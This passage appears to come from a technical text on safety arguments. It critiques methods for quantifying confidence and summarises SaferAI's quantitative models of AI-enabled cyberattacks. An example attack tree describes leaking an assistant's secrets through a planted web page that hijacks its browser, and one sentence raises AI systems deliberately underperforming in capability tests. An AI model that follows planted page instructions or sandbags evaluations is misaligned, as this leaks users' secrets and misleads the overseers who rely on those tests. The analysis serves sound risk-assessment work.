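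Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample for nine of the twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Of the other three, two had no reproducible worked example, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the test. In one case, the conclusion that a system was safe depended partly on its list of hazards being complete. With 85 percent confidence in the list, the method gave 89 percent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1 percent, confidence in safety fell only to 86 percent. The method would therefore give a reviewer high confidence in the system's safety even if the reviewer was almost certain that the list had gaps.

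Another method let good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about another. In an argument with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced strong evidence about one of them with evidence that its mitigation had probably failed. The top claim's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, the score dropped to 0.08. A coverage percentage can likewise hide a problem with one hazard and change with how the hazards are grouped.

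These examples show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they do so in normal use. For most of the methods, the only supporting evidence was an example with a plausible result. One group ran an experiment with 31 students, but apparently used the same data to tune the method and to test it. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on such a method to decide whether a critical system is safe enough to use until there is strong evidence that its results are trustworthy. They do not blame probability theory itself.

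Adding the doubts about the premises avoids the absurd result about the hazard list. If a conclusion follows deductively from its premises, it can be false only if at least one premise is false, so doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. With twenty premises, each 99 percent certain, the operator can be at least 80 percent confident in the conclusion. If one premise is a hazard list that nobody trusts, the guaranteed confidence falls to nearly zero.

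A reasoner is useful here because it can list every premise that a conclusion depends on. People still have to supply a confidence level for each premise, and the confidence that the rule guarantees for the conclusion falls as premises are added. With a hundred premises at 99 percent each, the rule guarantees no confidence at all, although the conclusion may well be true.

### Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

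In December 2025, a group led by the organisation SaferAI published one of the most detailed attempts so far to put numbers on the risks of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind, the yearly risk is

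attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Changes in the four factors compound. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do 200,000 dollars of damage per success. Together they cause 20 million dollars of damage a year. If AI increases every factor by half, the damage rises fivefold, to about 101 million dollars.

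Logic enters through the probability of success. The modellers break an attack into steps, taken mostly from the ATT&CK catalogue, and join the steps with AND and OR gates like those in an attack tree. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. For independent alternatives, an OR gate gives the chance that at least one works. The attack tree for the assistant's secrets can be given numbers in the same way. Suppose that within a year the network route works with probability 0.01, a planted page takes over the browser with probability 0.1, and the relay of the code runner's output then works with probability 0.2. If the two routes are independent, the chance of a leak is

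1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03

Modellers often add a "leak" term for routes missing from the tree. If these unknown routes work with probability 0.05, the total probability rises to about 0.08, most of it from outside the tree. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

The modellers used incident reports, case studies and published statistics to estimate the numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. An expert reviewed each model. In one check, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. To estimate how much AI helps, they asked what would change if attackers had a system that could solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each answer was a best guess with a range. A computer then drew values from these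 ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Nine human experts made these estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and each had to give 50. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different cybersecurity experts. The modellers could compare the two groups on the ransomware model. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When all the factors were combined, the increase in total risk predicted by the human experts could be more than ten times the increase predicted by the simulated ones.

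The models suggest that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the average. The decrease may therefore reflect how the estimates were made more than how attackers behave.

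The modellers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They list many reasons for caution:

- The ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the models probably understate the risk from rare, very large losses.
- Defenders do not respond to the attackers' use of AI.
- Attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, as if it had no safeguards.
- Entirely new kinds of attack are outside the method's scope.

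Ignoring safeguards and better defences makes the estimates too high, while leaving out new attacks and extreme losses makes them too low. The estimates are also already out of date, because "state of the art" in these models means October 2025, and AI systems have become far better at hacking since then.

Shared causes are a problem here too. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume, with little justification, that their parameters are independent. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so underestimating one ability can affect several steps. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related, and few of those relationships have any data behind them. Murray and colleagues note that if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly in tests, every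 model's risk estimates will be too low. Models of catastrophic attacks also can't be checked against a record of such attacks, because none have happened.

Comparisons between safeguards are more dependable than estimates of total damage, and Murray and colleagues recommend the models mainly for setting priorities. Two models can disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard helps more. Sometimes the logical structure is enough to compare two safeguards without any numbers. In the tree for the assistant's secrets, preventing the code runner's output from reaching the browser removes the whole second route. Even a perfect page filter could do no more than that, so cutting the connection is at least as good against this kind of leak as any page filter, whatever the probabilities are.
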